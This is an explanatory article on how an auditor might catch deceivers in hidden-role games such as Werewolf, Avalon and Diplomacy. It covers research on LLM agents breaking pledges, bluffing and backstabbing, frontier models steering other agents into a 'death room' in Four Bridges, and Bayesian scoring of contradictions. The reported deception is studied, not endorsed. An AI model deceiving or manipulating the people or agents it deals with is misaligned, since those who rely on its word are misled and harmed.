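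Seyedin and colleagues count a promise as broken when the gap between the stated and the actual amount exceeds 5 tokens or 25% of the stated amount. An agent who pledges 15 tokens and gives 11 has broken its promise, because the gap of 4 is 27% of the pledge. An agent who pledges 20 and gives 16 has not, because the gap is under 5 tokens and only 20% of the pledge.

The 5-token limit never changes a verdict. Nobody can pledge more than 20 tokens, so any gap above 5 tokens already exceeds 25% of the pledge. Only the 25% limit matters, and it is strict on small pledges. For example, an agent who pledges 4 tokens and gives 2 counts as breaking its word.

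Vague statements are harder to compare with actions. Seyedin and colleagues use a language model to sort them into high, medium and low intentions, which they treat as pledges of about 17.5, 11 and 3.5 tokens. "I believe in cooperation" is one of their examples of a high intention, so an agent who says this and contributes 13 of its 20 tokens would count as a promise-breaker, since 13 is 26% below 17.5. They acknowledge that the conversion adds noise. An auditor at the table would do better to leave such remarks out, or at least to keep them separate from explicit pledges.

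Qwen Plus was the least reliable of the six models tested, breaking 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises. Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of its decisions when the agents had no manager and couldn't communicate, but Seyedin and colleagues flagged just 0.9% of its promises as broken. An agent can thus contribute little without being dishonest about it, and a check on promises would miss the harm it does to the group.

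The rates also changed with the rules. In one set of games, the agents elected a manager who could punish them. When everyone could see the punishments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke none of their promises. When an agent couldn't tell who had punished it, these three models broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3%. Qwen broke about 21% in both conditions. Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times and give no estimate of the variation between runs, so the small increases could be due to chance.

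### How often do players do what they announced?

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of GPT-5 mini compete in games of up to 40 turns. Each agent built industry and an army, and could attack its neighbours to take their industry. Together, the agents wore down a natural environment that they all needed to survive. In most games, each agent could announce whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did.

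| Announcement | Next turn | Name | Counted as a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | no attack | honest peace | no |
| attack Ben | attacks Ben | honest threat | no |
| attack Ben | no attack | bluff | yes |
| attack Ben | attacks Cleo | diversion | yes |
| no attack | attacks Ben | backstab | yes |

When the instructions gave no permission to lie, 44% of announcements were lies by this definition, compared with 65% when the instructions explicitly allowed lying. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34% of all announcements. Backstabs, the only type in which an agent promises peace and then attacks, made up only 0.4% to 2% of announcements. Bluffs must account for the rest, roughly a quarter of announcements without permission and 30% with it.

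Some of these mismatches may not be lies. A turn passes between the announcement and the move, and an attack only succeeds against a weaker army. An agent that drops its plan because its target has rearmed counts as bluffing, even if it meant what it said. Still, the jump to 65% suggests that some mismatches are deliberate, since permission to lie wouldn't affect how often agents honestly change their plans.

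Asking players for their plans first can separate a planned lie from a change of mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six well-known economic games. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan of what it would announce and do. It then made its announcement, heard the others and chose its move. When an agent didn't do what it had announced, the researchers counted this as premeditated if the announcement already differed from the planned move.

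How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. When all five agents used the same model, the rates ranged as follows:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, so players benefit from coordinating honestly. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, which tempts each of them to order the expensive dish at the others' expense.

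In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of them were premeditated. But when GPT-5.2 played the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which somebody must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, only 4.5% were. In that game, the agents mostly seem to have changed their minds after hearing the others. Shi and colleagues point out that a written plan may not reflect what drives a model's choice. An auditor in a hidden-role game wouldn't have the plan anyway, and the claim log looks the same whether Ben planned to break his promise or decided to at the last moment.

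The log also doesn't record whether a broken promise did any harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements, slightly more than GPT-5.2. But the Llama agents typically announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and they averaged a payoff of 2.99 each. The GPT agents typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they averaged 2.00. An auditor that only counted mismatches would rate the two groups about equally untrustworthy, although only the GPT agents were trying to take advantage of the other diners.

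How often a player goes against its announcements early in a game doesn't necessarily predict how often it will do so later either. Claude went against all of its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment with single-round versions of the same games. Nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average. The experimenters assigned these announcements so that every model would face the same situations, which makes the figure a poor measure of how often a model breaks promises it chose to make.

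The experiment is more useful for showing how much the reasons for departing from an announced plan can differ. Shi and colleagues sorted the departures by whether they helped or hurt the agent and the group. In the Tragedy of the Commons, where a lake collapses if the group catches too many fish, agents often caught fewer than they had announced to save the lake. This breaks a promise by the usual definition, but few people would blame them for it.

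A language model also rated the reasoning behind 20,428 departures. In most of them, the agent showed little or no awareness that it was going back on its word, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign of unreflective payoff-seeking more than deliberate deception. This interpretation may go too far, because their prompt asked for only brief reasoning and an agent could have noticed the conflict without mentioning it. Still, a mismatch alone doesn't prove that an agent meant to deceive.

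### Deceiving without breaking a promise

A player can also mislead the group and then do what they said they would. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to an agent alone in a room, and the fourth is a "death room" that costs points. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone knows.

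Casey and colleagues tested eight frontier models as the informed agent and judged its behaviour deceptive in about 286 of 392 runs (73%). They classified only three runs as bluffs, in which the agent offered to take the death room and then went elsewhere. Far more often, the agent proposed the death room to another agent or kept quiet while another agent planned to enter it. Claude Opus 5 proposed it to another agent in 90% of its runs.

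Suppose Ana suggests that Ben take the north room, says she will take the south room, and then takes it. Her actions match her words, so checking whether she kept her promise would reveal no contradiction, even if she knew the north room was deadly.

The 73% figure depends on a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent. Each run has only one label, so some runs in other categories may also contain broken offers. But even if Casey and colleagues missed several times as many bluffs as they found, comparing promises with moves would have caught only a small part of the deception.

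### Does the mismatch show before the harm is done?

Diplomacy is a good game for comparing words with actions because players depend on promises and often break them. Each player controls a European power and negotiates with the others, often in private. The players then write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. The game has no hidden roles, but players don't know whether an ally is about to attack.

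A player can compare a promise of peace with the attack that breaks it only once the orders are revealed, when the attack is already under way. The comparison can warn the player about the next round, but it comes too late to warn of the first betrayal.

The way allies talk may give earlier signs of betrayal. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) reports that sudden changes in the balance of positive sentiment, politeness and structured discourse between two allies signal an imminent betrayal. Predictions based on these cues anticipated betrayals better than the players did. However, the cues concern the tone and organisation of the messages, and they don't show that future betrayers contradicted themselves or that their moves had already stopped matching their promises.

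Tone may also be easier to fake than a record of kept promises. *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023) finds that pronouns are a key marker of trustworthiness in Diplomacy conversations, but warns that players can use such cues to deceive.

The timing is much the same in Bhandary and colleagues' game. Agents can recognise a backstab when the attack happens and a bluff when no attack comes, though a bluff may have done little damage. In games where the agents also saw a summary of how truthful their neighbours had been, they lied about as often overall but backstabbed less. A record of players' truthfulness may therefore discourage later attacks even if it comes too late to help an earlier victim.

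In the token game, players may be able to tell that pledges and contributions don't match without knowing who is responsible. If five agents each pledge 15 tokens and the pool receives 71 instead of 75, somebody gave less than promised. The manager sees each contribution, but ordinary players see only the total, like Avalon players who know that a mission failed but not who failed it.

In Werewolf, the voting method affects how soon the auditor can use a mismatch between a player's accusations and vote. If players vote one at a time and Ben votes for Cara after accusing Dan all day, those who haven't voted yet can react. If everyone votes at once, the mismatch is revealed only as Cara is exiled, so the auditor can use it only on later days, if the game continues.

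### What a mismatch says about a hidden role

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether a mismatch points to a werewolf. However, it compares a player's actions with a computed estimate of what the player should believe, not with what the player said aloud.

Their Werewolf games have nine language-model players, three of them werewolves. For each player, a program estimates the probability that every other player holds each role. It uses only what that player can see, such as public claims and votes and the player's own secret information. After each event it updates the estimate:

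logit(new) = logit(old) + w × d × c

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), w is the weight of that type of event, d is the direction in which it points, and c is how credible the player finds its source. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 37.5% chance that Ben is a werewolf, and then somebody accuses him. If w × d = 1, the accusation raises her estimate to about 57% when the accuser's credibility is 0.8, but only to about 42% when it is 0.2. Gao and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the estimate is a reasonable guide but doesn't calculate what a perfect player would believe.

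They then check whether the player acts against the top suspect. They divide departures from the estimate into three types:

- harmful: a villager ignores a strong suspect without a clear reason, and the village suffers for it
- justified: the estimate is vague or incomplete, and the player makes a better choice using something else from the conversation
- strategic: a player goes against the estimate on purpose, for example to mislead the others

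The same vote for Cara instead of Dan could be any of these types. Telling which one it is usually requires knowing the true roles, and sometimes the player's reasons. Gao and colleagues offer the types as a guide for reviewing games and didn't count how many departures belong to each.

They measured how often actions matched the top suspect. The rate was 37.0% when only the good side saw the estimates and 9.2% when only the werewolves saw them. An auditor couldn't use this difference to identify deceivers, because the low figure seems mostly to reflect secret knowledge that the auditor doesn't have. Werewolves know their partners, so the estimate for a werewolf normally ranks a partner as the top suspect, and a werewolf rarely wants to attack a partner.

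The good side's actions also departed from the estimate 63% of the time, which should concern an auditor. Many of those departures may have been reasonable, because the top suspect was a werewolf in only 49.3% of cases, against 37.5% for a random choice among the other eight players, and the estimates barely separated werewolves from the rest. In a separate test, pressing players harder to follow the estimate raised agreement only from 25% to 28%. The good side won 36.2% of games with the extra pressure and 41.2% without it, a difference that could easily be chance with 80 games in each group.

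Neither these experiments nor the games of Yuan and colleagues measure how often honest players and deceivers each vote against their own stated suspicions or break their promises. Broken announcements were common in the games of announced moves even though no agent belonged to a secret opposing side, so they show only that an agent is unreliable in that game.

In a hidden-role game, a broken promise is evidence that a player is a deceiver only if honest players keep their promises more often than deceivers do. The larger the difference, the stronger the evidence. Honest players may not be more reliable, however. A villager who promised to vote to eliminate Dan should break that promise if the Seer reveals that Cara is a werewolf, while a werewolf may keep many small promises to earn the trust needed for one decisive vote.

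Avalon missions are an exception because the rules allow only evil players to vote for failure. If a two-person mission gets two votes for failure, both players are evil, no matter how reliably they have kept their promises.

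## How much should one contradiction raise suspicion?

A contradiction should raise suspicion only as far as deceivers contradict themselves more often than honest players do. The number that expresses this is the likelihood ratio, the share of deceivers who show a sign divided by the share of honest players who show it. Bayes' rule turns it into a new level of suspicion:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

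The odds are the probability that a player is a deceiver divided by the probability that they aren't, so a probability of 1/3 means odds of 0.5.

Suppose a villager plays Werewolf with six other people, two of whom are werewolves. Before anyone speaks, each of the six has a 1/3 chance of being a werewolf, or odds of 0.5. An auditor then flags 40% of deceivers and 25% of honest players for contradicting themselves. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, so a flag raises a player's odds of being a werewolf to 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. That is a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 44%, so a flagged player is still more likely to be honest.

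The absence of a flag is also evidence, because this auditor leaves 60% of deceivers and 75% of honest players unflagged. That ratio of 0.8 lowers the probability that an unflagged player is a deceiver from 33% to 29%. The table compares three auditors with invented rates, and the next section gives measured rates for people.

| Deceivers flagged | Honest players flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Suspicion after a flag | Suspicion without a flag |
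|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 44% | 29% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 75% | 18% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 43% | 11% |

The auditor in the last row catches the most deceivers, but its flags are the weakest evidence of deception because it also flags most honest players. It is more useful for clearing players than for identifying deceivers.

The level of suspicion a flag justifies also depends on how likely each player was to be guilty beforehand, which changes during a game. If a villager is left with two other players, one of them a werewolf, each starts at 50%, and a ratio of 1.6 raises that to 62%. In the Among Us-style games of Yuan and colleagues, a crew member faces one impostor among five others, so each starts at 20%. Impostors there made untrue claims about 1.4 times as often as the crew, so one claim proven false would raise suspicion only to about 26%.

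### Talkative players

An auditor that flags anyone with at least one contradiction will flag talkative players more often, whatever their role. Eight statements form 28 pairs, and twenty form 190. Suppose the auditor wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs as contradictory, and its errors are independent. A player who makes eight consistent statements then has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%, of being flagged, and a player who makes twenty has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 85%.

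These errors make a flag weaker evidence against anyone who talks a lot. In the next table, the auditor finds a real contradiction in 40% of deceivers and 10% of honest players. False contradictions add to both rates. The starting suspicion is again 1/3.

| | Deceivers flagged | Honest players flagged | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false contradictions | 40% | 10% | 4 | 67% |
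| 8 statements | 55% | 32% | 1.7 | 46% |
| 20 statements | 91% | 87% | 1.05 | 34% |

With twenty statements, the flag is almost worthless. An error rate of 1% is also optimistic for some methods. Nie and colleagues' pairwise classifier flagged 5.5% of the lines people typed to chatbots. If those flags were independent, a person would have a 36% chance of getting at least one within eight lines and a 68% chance within twenty.

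The standard remedy in statistics is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false contradiction below 5%, the auditor can accept an error rate of 0.18% per pair when there are 28 pairs, but only 0.026% when there are 190. The correction works even if the errors are related, but a test this strict will also miss many real contradictions.

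Having a second judge check each conflict takes less work. If that judge also wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, independently of the first, both are wrong on only 0.01%, and the chance of a false contradiction among 190 pairs falls to about 2%. Two judges tend to misread the same ambiguous sentences, though, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The auditor can also compare each player with honest players who talk as much. At a 1% error rate per pair of statements, twenty statements produce 1.9 false contradictions on average, so two in such a log are not unusual. Eight statements produce only 0.28, so two in a log that short deserve attention. Dividing the number of contradictions by the number of pairs can overcorrect, because a deceiver could hide one clumsy lie by making many harmless remarks.

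### Several contradictions from one mistake

The 85% figure assumes independent errors, but real errors cluster. In a log of twenty statements, each statement belongs to 19 pairs, so one misheard name can create several false contradictions at once. If false contradictions always came in groups of five, with the same average of 1.9 per player, only about 32% of honest players would have any, but each of those players would have at least five and look very suspicious.

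Players' own mistakes have the same effect. Suppose Cleo wrongly remembers that the village voted on Dan on the first day instead of the second. Five of her later statements rely on that memory, and each conflicts with the record. If an auditor applies a likelihood ratio of 1.6 for each conflict, it multiplies the odds by 1.6⁵ = 10.5, which raises its suspicion of Cleo from 33% to 84%. If it counts the mistake once, its suspicion rises to 44%.

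Multiplying is correct only if each new ratio takes the earlier evidence into account:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

Once Cleo has the day wrong, she will probably repeat the mistake whether she is honest or not, so the later ratios are close to 1. The auditor can count several conflicts as one if correcting a single claim would remove them all. If Cleo also gives two incompatible accounts of something unrelated to the vote, that is separate evidence, and the auditor can multiply in its ratio.

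### Counting whole role assignments

The calculations so far treat each player separately, but two of the six are werewolves, so evidence against one player partly clears the others. To account for this, the villager can list all 15 possible pairs of werewolves and weigh each pair by the evidence.

Suppose the auditor that flags 40% of deceivers and 25% of honest players examines all six players and flags only Ana. Each of the five pairs that include Ana gets a weight of 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, for a total of 6.4. Each of the ten pairs without her gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, also for a total of 6.4. The totals are equal, so Ana has a 50% probability of being a werewolf, compared with 44% when the villager ignores the results for the other five players.

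The method is most useful when players make rival claims. Suppose Ana and Ben both claim to be the only Seer, and exactly one is telling the truth. If honest players never falsely claim to be the Seer, the other is a werewolf. The liar is either Ana or Ben, and the second werewolf is one of the remaining four players, which leaves 2 × 4 = 8 assignments. If all eight are equally likely, each claimant is a werewolf with probability 1/2, and each of the other four with probability 1/4. The conflict therefore raises suspicion of the truthful claimant as much as of the liar.

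If the auditor now flags Ana for contradicting herself, with a ratio of 1.6, the four assignments in which she is a werewolf become more likely. Her probability of being a werewolf rises from 50% to 62%, and Ben's falls to 38% even though he has said nothing new. The other four players stay at 25% each.

How much a contradiction should raise suspicion depends on which roles are in the game. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026) includes the transcript of a five-player game with one werewolf, one Seer, two villagers and one "possessed" player, a human who sides with the werewolf. After the real Seer claims the role, the possessed player claims it too and accuses the Seer of being the werewolf. The actual werewolf is a third player who mostly asks questions. For a villager in this game, each of the other four players starts with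 a 1/4 chance of being the werewolf. After the two claims, eight role assignments remain possible, and each of the other four is the werewolf in two of them, so the chance is still 1/4 for each.

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) applies the same idea to Avalon. Its program starts with 60 equally likely role assignments and multiplies the weight of each by the chance that players with those roles would have acted as they did. It also rules out assignments that the game has made impossible, such as one in which everybody on a failed mission is good.

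Language models can fail at this bookkeeping. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) gave models the five-player Avalon puzzle from the previous section, in which two failed missions clear the fifth player. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 didn't solve it. In the answer the paper quotes, the model gave every player a 50% chance of being evil. Larger models solved the puzzle.

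Rahimirad and colleagues therefore built an agent, GRAIL, in which a separate program does the counting. The program enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil, and a small neural network trained on more than 100,000 games estimates what the proposed teams, votes and mission results imply about each player. A language model checks the chat for contradictions, hints of alliances and slips that reveal secret knowledge. Its output is limited to whether suspicion of a player should be higher, lower or the same. "Higher" moves that player's starting probability from 0.5 to 0.5 + β, where β is close to zero early in the game and grows later. A β of 0.1, for example, has the same effect as a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

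In games between agents, even this modest adjustment helped GRAIL reach confident and accurate beliefs by the third round, rather than the fourth or fifth without the chat. The chat made more difference against human opponents. But GRAIL still won 75% of its games when it ignored the chat and a small language model wrote its messages, so most of its strength came from the public record. Rahimirad and colleagues didn't measure how much of the chat's benefit came from contradictions rather than the other cues.

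### CSP4SDG

*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general system that scores whole role assignments without any training. It treats the game as a constraint satisfaction problem, where the goal is to find assignments that meet a list of conditions. GPT-4.1 mini extracts four types of condition from the log.

| Type | Example | Effect on an assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | the night's victim was not in the Mafia | removed if it disagrees |
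| Phenomenon | a mission got two votes for failure, so at least two members are evil | removed if it disagrees |
| Assertion | "I am Percival", "X is evil" | score multiplied by 10,000 if it agrees |
| Hypothesis | a mild suspicion, a vote, a proposed team | score raised slightly if it agrees |

(Percival is a good player in Avalon who knows that one of two people is Merlin.) Evidence and phenomena are hard constraints, and assertions and hypotheses are soft ones. An assignment a that survives the hard constraints gets the score

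S(a) = 10,000ᵏ × (1 + sum of the weights of the hypotheses that hold in a)

where k is the number of assertions that hold in a. Dividing each score by the total of all scores gives the probabilities.

Xu and colleagues set the hypothesis weights either by hand, with values between 0.1 and 0.5, or by information gain, the amount by which a hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the roles. With 15 equally likely pairs of werewolves, "Dan is a werewolf" would leave 5 pairs, a gain of 1.58 bits, and "Dan is good" would leave 10, a gain of 0.58 bits. An accusation would thus count nearly three times as much as a defence. But information gain is calculated as if the statement were true, so a lie can score as highly as the truth.

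The weight of 10,000 is a more serious problem. If one player says "Dan is evil" and nobody contradicts this, the system multiplies the odds that Dan is evil by 10,000, regardless of who said it. A suspicion of 33% becomes 99.98%. Xu and colleagues prove that such weights work almost like hard constraints when every assertion is true, but in these games deceivers also make assertions, which may be false.

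A contradiction also never counts against the person who made it. If Ana says she is a villager and later that she is the Seer, the system supports both versions equally and infers nothing about her honesty. In the example with two Seers, this scoring would reverse the result, making the claimants less suspicious than the other players. Because it has no rule against a villager falsely claiming to be the Seer, 20 assignments share the top score, 10 with Ana as the Seer and 10 with Ben. Each claimant is a werewolf in 4 of the 20 (20%), and each of the other four players in 8 (40%). Adding the missing rule as a hard constraint would restore the figures of 1/2 for each claimant and 1/4 for each other player.

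Xu and colleagues tested the system on three sets of human games: the 21 six-player Avalon games of Stepputtis and colleagues, 44 Mafia games with 4 to 10 players, and 12,699 Avalon games that record votes and missions but no chat. They compared it with language models that read the game directly, and with models that also received the solver's answer. The table shows the results for an observer who sees only public information. The first number in each cell is the average probability given to a player's true role, and the second is the share of players whose role is correct in the highest-scoring assignment. The results exclude four games in which a good player lied about their role.

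| Method | Avalon | Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, hard constraints only | 28% / 24% | 70% / 90% |
| Solver with assertions | 33% / 29% | 70% / 90% |
| Solver with assertions and hypotheses (information gain) | 34% / 30% | 73% / 76% |
| GPT-4o mini, whole chat | 14% / 20% | 56% / 62% |
| GPT-4o mini with the full solver's answer | 19% / 16% | 69% / 74% |
| Chance, according to the paper | 27% | 68% |

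The solver clearly beats GPT-4o mini, and the differences are statistically significant, but that model is easy to beat because it did worse than chance. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as badly on the Avalon games, though all of these models are now old. The solver's advantage over chance is small. Going by the first number, assertions and hypotheses together add six percentage points in Avalon and three in Mafia.

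In Mafia, the hypotheses lower the second number from 90% to 76%, although Xu and colleagues write that extra soft cues never lower the score. But the 90% looks too high. With only hard constraints, every remaining assignment has the same score, so picking one at random should be right about 70% of the time, the same as the first number. The extra 20 points probably come from how the solver breaks ties, perhaps because the order of the players in the files matches their roles. The drop to 76% may therefore be weak evidence about whether the chat helps.

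On the large set without chat, treating votes and proposed teams as soft evidence improved the observer's average with six players (from 29.0% to 32.6%) and nine (from 30.2% to 36.0%), and hardly changed it with seven. With five, eight and ten players, it lowered the average slightly, leaving it below the language model's. The abstract's claim that the system beats the language models "in every inference scenario" doesn't hold for these three cases.

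In the two Avalon games among the four omitted, a good player claimed a false role. With assertions included, the highest-scoring assignment got no player's role right, compared with 5% from hard constraints alone. Two games are too few to establish a pattern, but a system that gives nearly full weight to every firm claim would be expected to fail this way.

### Who is making the claim?

A listener should give an accusation less weight when the speaker is probably a deceiver. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, tested whether language models do this. They took 1,224 messages from seven-player Werewolf games in which one player suspected or accused another, and showed them to 40 open-weight models in the position of a village-side player. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (certainly village) to +3 (certainly werewolf), then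 read the message and reported how far its ratings moved.

When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 points if the accuser was on the village side and 0.96 if on the werewolves' side. When it distrusted an accuser from the werewolves' side, its suspicion still rose by 0.14. Werewolves have good reason to accuse villagers, so such an accusation should hardly raise suspicion and might well lower it. Suspicion fell only among models with at least 30 billion parameters, by an average of 0.12 points. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters, so stronger models may take better account of who is speaking.

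The credibility factor in Gao and colleagues' formula provides this discount. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so a credibility of 0.5, which halves the amount added, reduces a likelihood ratio of 6 to its square root, about 2.4.

Pointing out a contradiction requires less trust from the other players than a plain accusation if they can check both statements for themselves. A villager's contradiction is still real when a werewolf points it out. But a werewolf will point out villagers' contradictions and ignore a partner's, so the group should check everyone's statements for contradictions before comparing players.

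### Running suspicion scores

A simpler way to track suspicion is to update a single score for each player after every statement. The formula that Agarwal and colleagues use in their Werewolf games is a case of this, called exponential smoothing. Its general form is

D(new) = a × s + (1 − a) × D(old)

where s is the suspicion aroused by the latest statement, D is the running score, and a is the weight of that statement. With their value of a = 0.7, a statement makes up 70% of the score when it is made, 21% after one more statement, and about 6% after two.

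Suppose a player starts at 0.33, contradicts themselves (s = 0.9), and then makes three harmless remarks (s = 0.2 each). The last column of the table shows Bayes' rule for comparison, with a likelihood ratio of 6 for the contradiction and 0.8 for each harmless remark. s measures how deceptive a statement seems, while Bayes' rule gives the probability that the player is a werewolf, so the two scales differ.

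| | Smoothed score | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 33% |
| Contradiction | 0.73 | 75% |
| Harmless remark | 0.36 | 71% |
| Harmless remark | 0.25 | 66% |
| Harmless remark | 0.21 | 61% |

Both methods react similarly to the contradiction, but three remarks later the smoothed score is lower than it was at the start. Smoothing suits a quantity that changes over time, such as how trustworthy a player currently sounds. But a player's role stays the same for the whole game, so a contradiction from the first day is just as informative on the third, unless the player has explained it.

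The loss is greatest when an early contradiction is decisive. Suppose Dan claims to be the Seer and says he inspected Ben on the first night and found a villager. The village exiles Ben anyway, and he turns out to be a werewolf. If only werewolves falsely claim to be the Seer, Bayes' rule raises the probability that Dan is a werewolf to 100%, and nothing he says afterwards can lower it. His smoothed score reaches only 0.80, even with s = 1, and three harmless remarks then bring it down to 0.22.

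With a smaller a, old evidence fades from the score more slowly, but new evidence also changes it less. With a = 0.2, Dan's score would rise only from 0.33 to 0.47. It is better to keep decisive facts out of the average. Gao and colleagues do something similar by locking beliefs that a player knows for certain, such as a werewolf's knowledge of a partner, so that ordinary public events can't change them.

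## Do people who lie contradict themselves more than people who tell the truth?

In interview experiments, people who lie contradict themselves slightly more often within one account than people who tell the truth, but they change their story between two accounts about as much. Psychologists usually study this with mock suspects, some of whom commit a staged crime and then claim to have been doing something harmless. None of these experiments involved a hidden-role game, but their measured rates can be compared with the invented ones in the previous section.

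### A widespread belief

Most people expect liars to be inconsistent. When Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people about 17 features of speech, 76% said that liars show more inconsistencies, 15% saw no difference and 6% thought liars show fewer. Hudson and colleagues cite a 2003 survey by Strömwall and Granhag in which 82% of police officers believed that a suspect's successive statements are more consistent when they are true.

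The share of police officers who call inconsistency a sign of lying depends on how researchers ask. *Police Officers' Perceptions of Statement Inconsistency*, by Deeb, Vrij and colleagues, reports that up to 87% of officers in earlier surveys picked it from a list of possible signs. When the researchers instead asked 71 officers in Australia, Canada and Britain to name the verbal cues they use, only 46% mentioned it. These officers relied on contradictions more than on other changes in a statement. They tended to read omissions as a sign of lying and additions as a sign of honesty. Officers with more years of interviewing were less inclined to treat repetition as a sign of truth (a correlation of −0.31). Only one in ten of the Australian officers who received the survey answered it, so the sample may not be typical.

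Psychologists call the belief that liars contradict themselves more than truth-tellers the consistency heuristic. A consistency auditor applies the same rule with a more complete record of what was said, so it makes the same mistakes if the rule is wrong.

### Repeating a story and rebuilding one

In 1999, the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis to explain why liars might not contradict themselves more than truth-tellers. Liars know that inconsistency looks bad, so they prepare a story and try to repeat it. Truth-tellers rebuild their account from memory each time, so they drop some details and add others. Liars may forget parts of their invented story, but their efforts to repeat it can make up for that.

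People's accounts of their own tactics fit this idea. *Suspects' Consistency in Statements Concerning Two Events* (Deeb, Vrij and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Leins, Fisher and Vrij in which 88% of liars said they had tried to be consistent in their second interview, compared with 42% of truth-tellers.

Granhag and Strömwall interviewed people immediately after an event, four days later, and a week after that. Across several such studies, liars were at least as consistent as truth-tellers. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, point out that this design made lying fairly easy. The participants knew that more interviews would follow, so they could rehearse. The questions covered only the main points of the event, which a liar could prepare for, and the immediate first interview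 helped to fix the story in memory. A werewolf in a game has the first of these advantages too, because they know from the start that the questions will continue.

Hudson and colleagues found much the same with only three minutes between accounts. In their experiment, 87 truth-tellers watched a short documentary about caterpillars and butterflies. Another 73 people stole a USB stick and read a one-page synopsis so that they could claim to have watched the film. Everyone then described the documentary twice. Liars and truth-tellers did not differ significantly in how many details they repeated or dropped, but truth-tellers added more new ones, so the liars were slightly more consistent if every addition counts as an inconsistency.

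The number of changes would be a problem for an auditor. People who told the story in its normal order both times repeated 61 details on average and dropped 63. Truth-tellers among them also added 48. Hudson and colleagues counted very small units, so "a white male narrating" counted as three details, and larger units would give smaller numbers. Even so, honest people changed a large part of their account after three minutes.

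### Experiments in which liars were less consistent

Other experiments did find a difference. Deeb and colleagues showed 150 people a four-minute video of three undercover agents discussing a trip to Prague and then a suspected terrorist plot. Half the participants described both topics truthfully, while the rest told the truth about Prague but invented a story about the plot. Each person was interviewed again ten minutes after the first interview.

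Truth-tellers repeated more of what they had said about the plot. The difference was d = 0.91, where d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the second interview simply asked for the story again, the difference was 0.68. (The paper's abstract has this backwards and reports that liars repeated more.)

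Lying may not have caused the difference, because liars also repeated less about Prague, which they described truthfully (d = 0.62). The instructions may be part of the reason. Truth-tellers had to report everything so that the interviewer wouldn't think they were hiding something, while liars believed that the interviewer might be a spy, which gave them a good reason to say less about both topics. Contradictions were too rare to analyse, so the experiment doesn't show whether liars contradict themselves more than truth-tellers.

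*The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* reports an experiment in which students completed a scavenger hunt in two areas of a campus. Most of them then described one area truthfully and made up a visit to buildings they had not entered. When they gave both accounts again a week later, the truthful ones were more consistent and more detailed. The students had only five or six minutes to prepare their lies, so the invented visits were probably easy to forget.

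Masip and colleagues had earlier tried to remove the advantages that liars had in Granhag and Strömwall's studies. They had 24 guilty participants commit a mock crime and 24 innocent ones carry out four harmless tasks. The guilty participants could ask the experimenter about those tasks to build an alibi. Everyone then answered 16 specific questions, such as what the first task was and how many chairs were in the office. They had to answer quickly, and a week later they got the same questions again without warning.

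This time the innocent participants gave the same answer more often. A statistical rule based on the share of matching answers classified 69% of the participants correctly. Classification based on evasive answers, such as "I don't remember", was 87% accurate. The two measures can conflict, because someone who says "I don't remember" in both interviews has answered consistently. When Masip and colleagues stopped counting repeated evasions as consistent, accuracy rose to 94%. An auditor should likewise leave non-answers out of a consistency score, because a deceiver could otherwise score well by evading questions.

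The table converts the results of these two experiments into likelihood ratios. Suspicion starts at 1/3, as it did for the villager facing two werewolves among six players.

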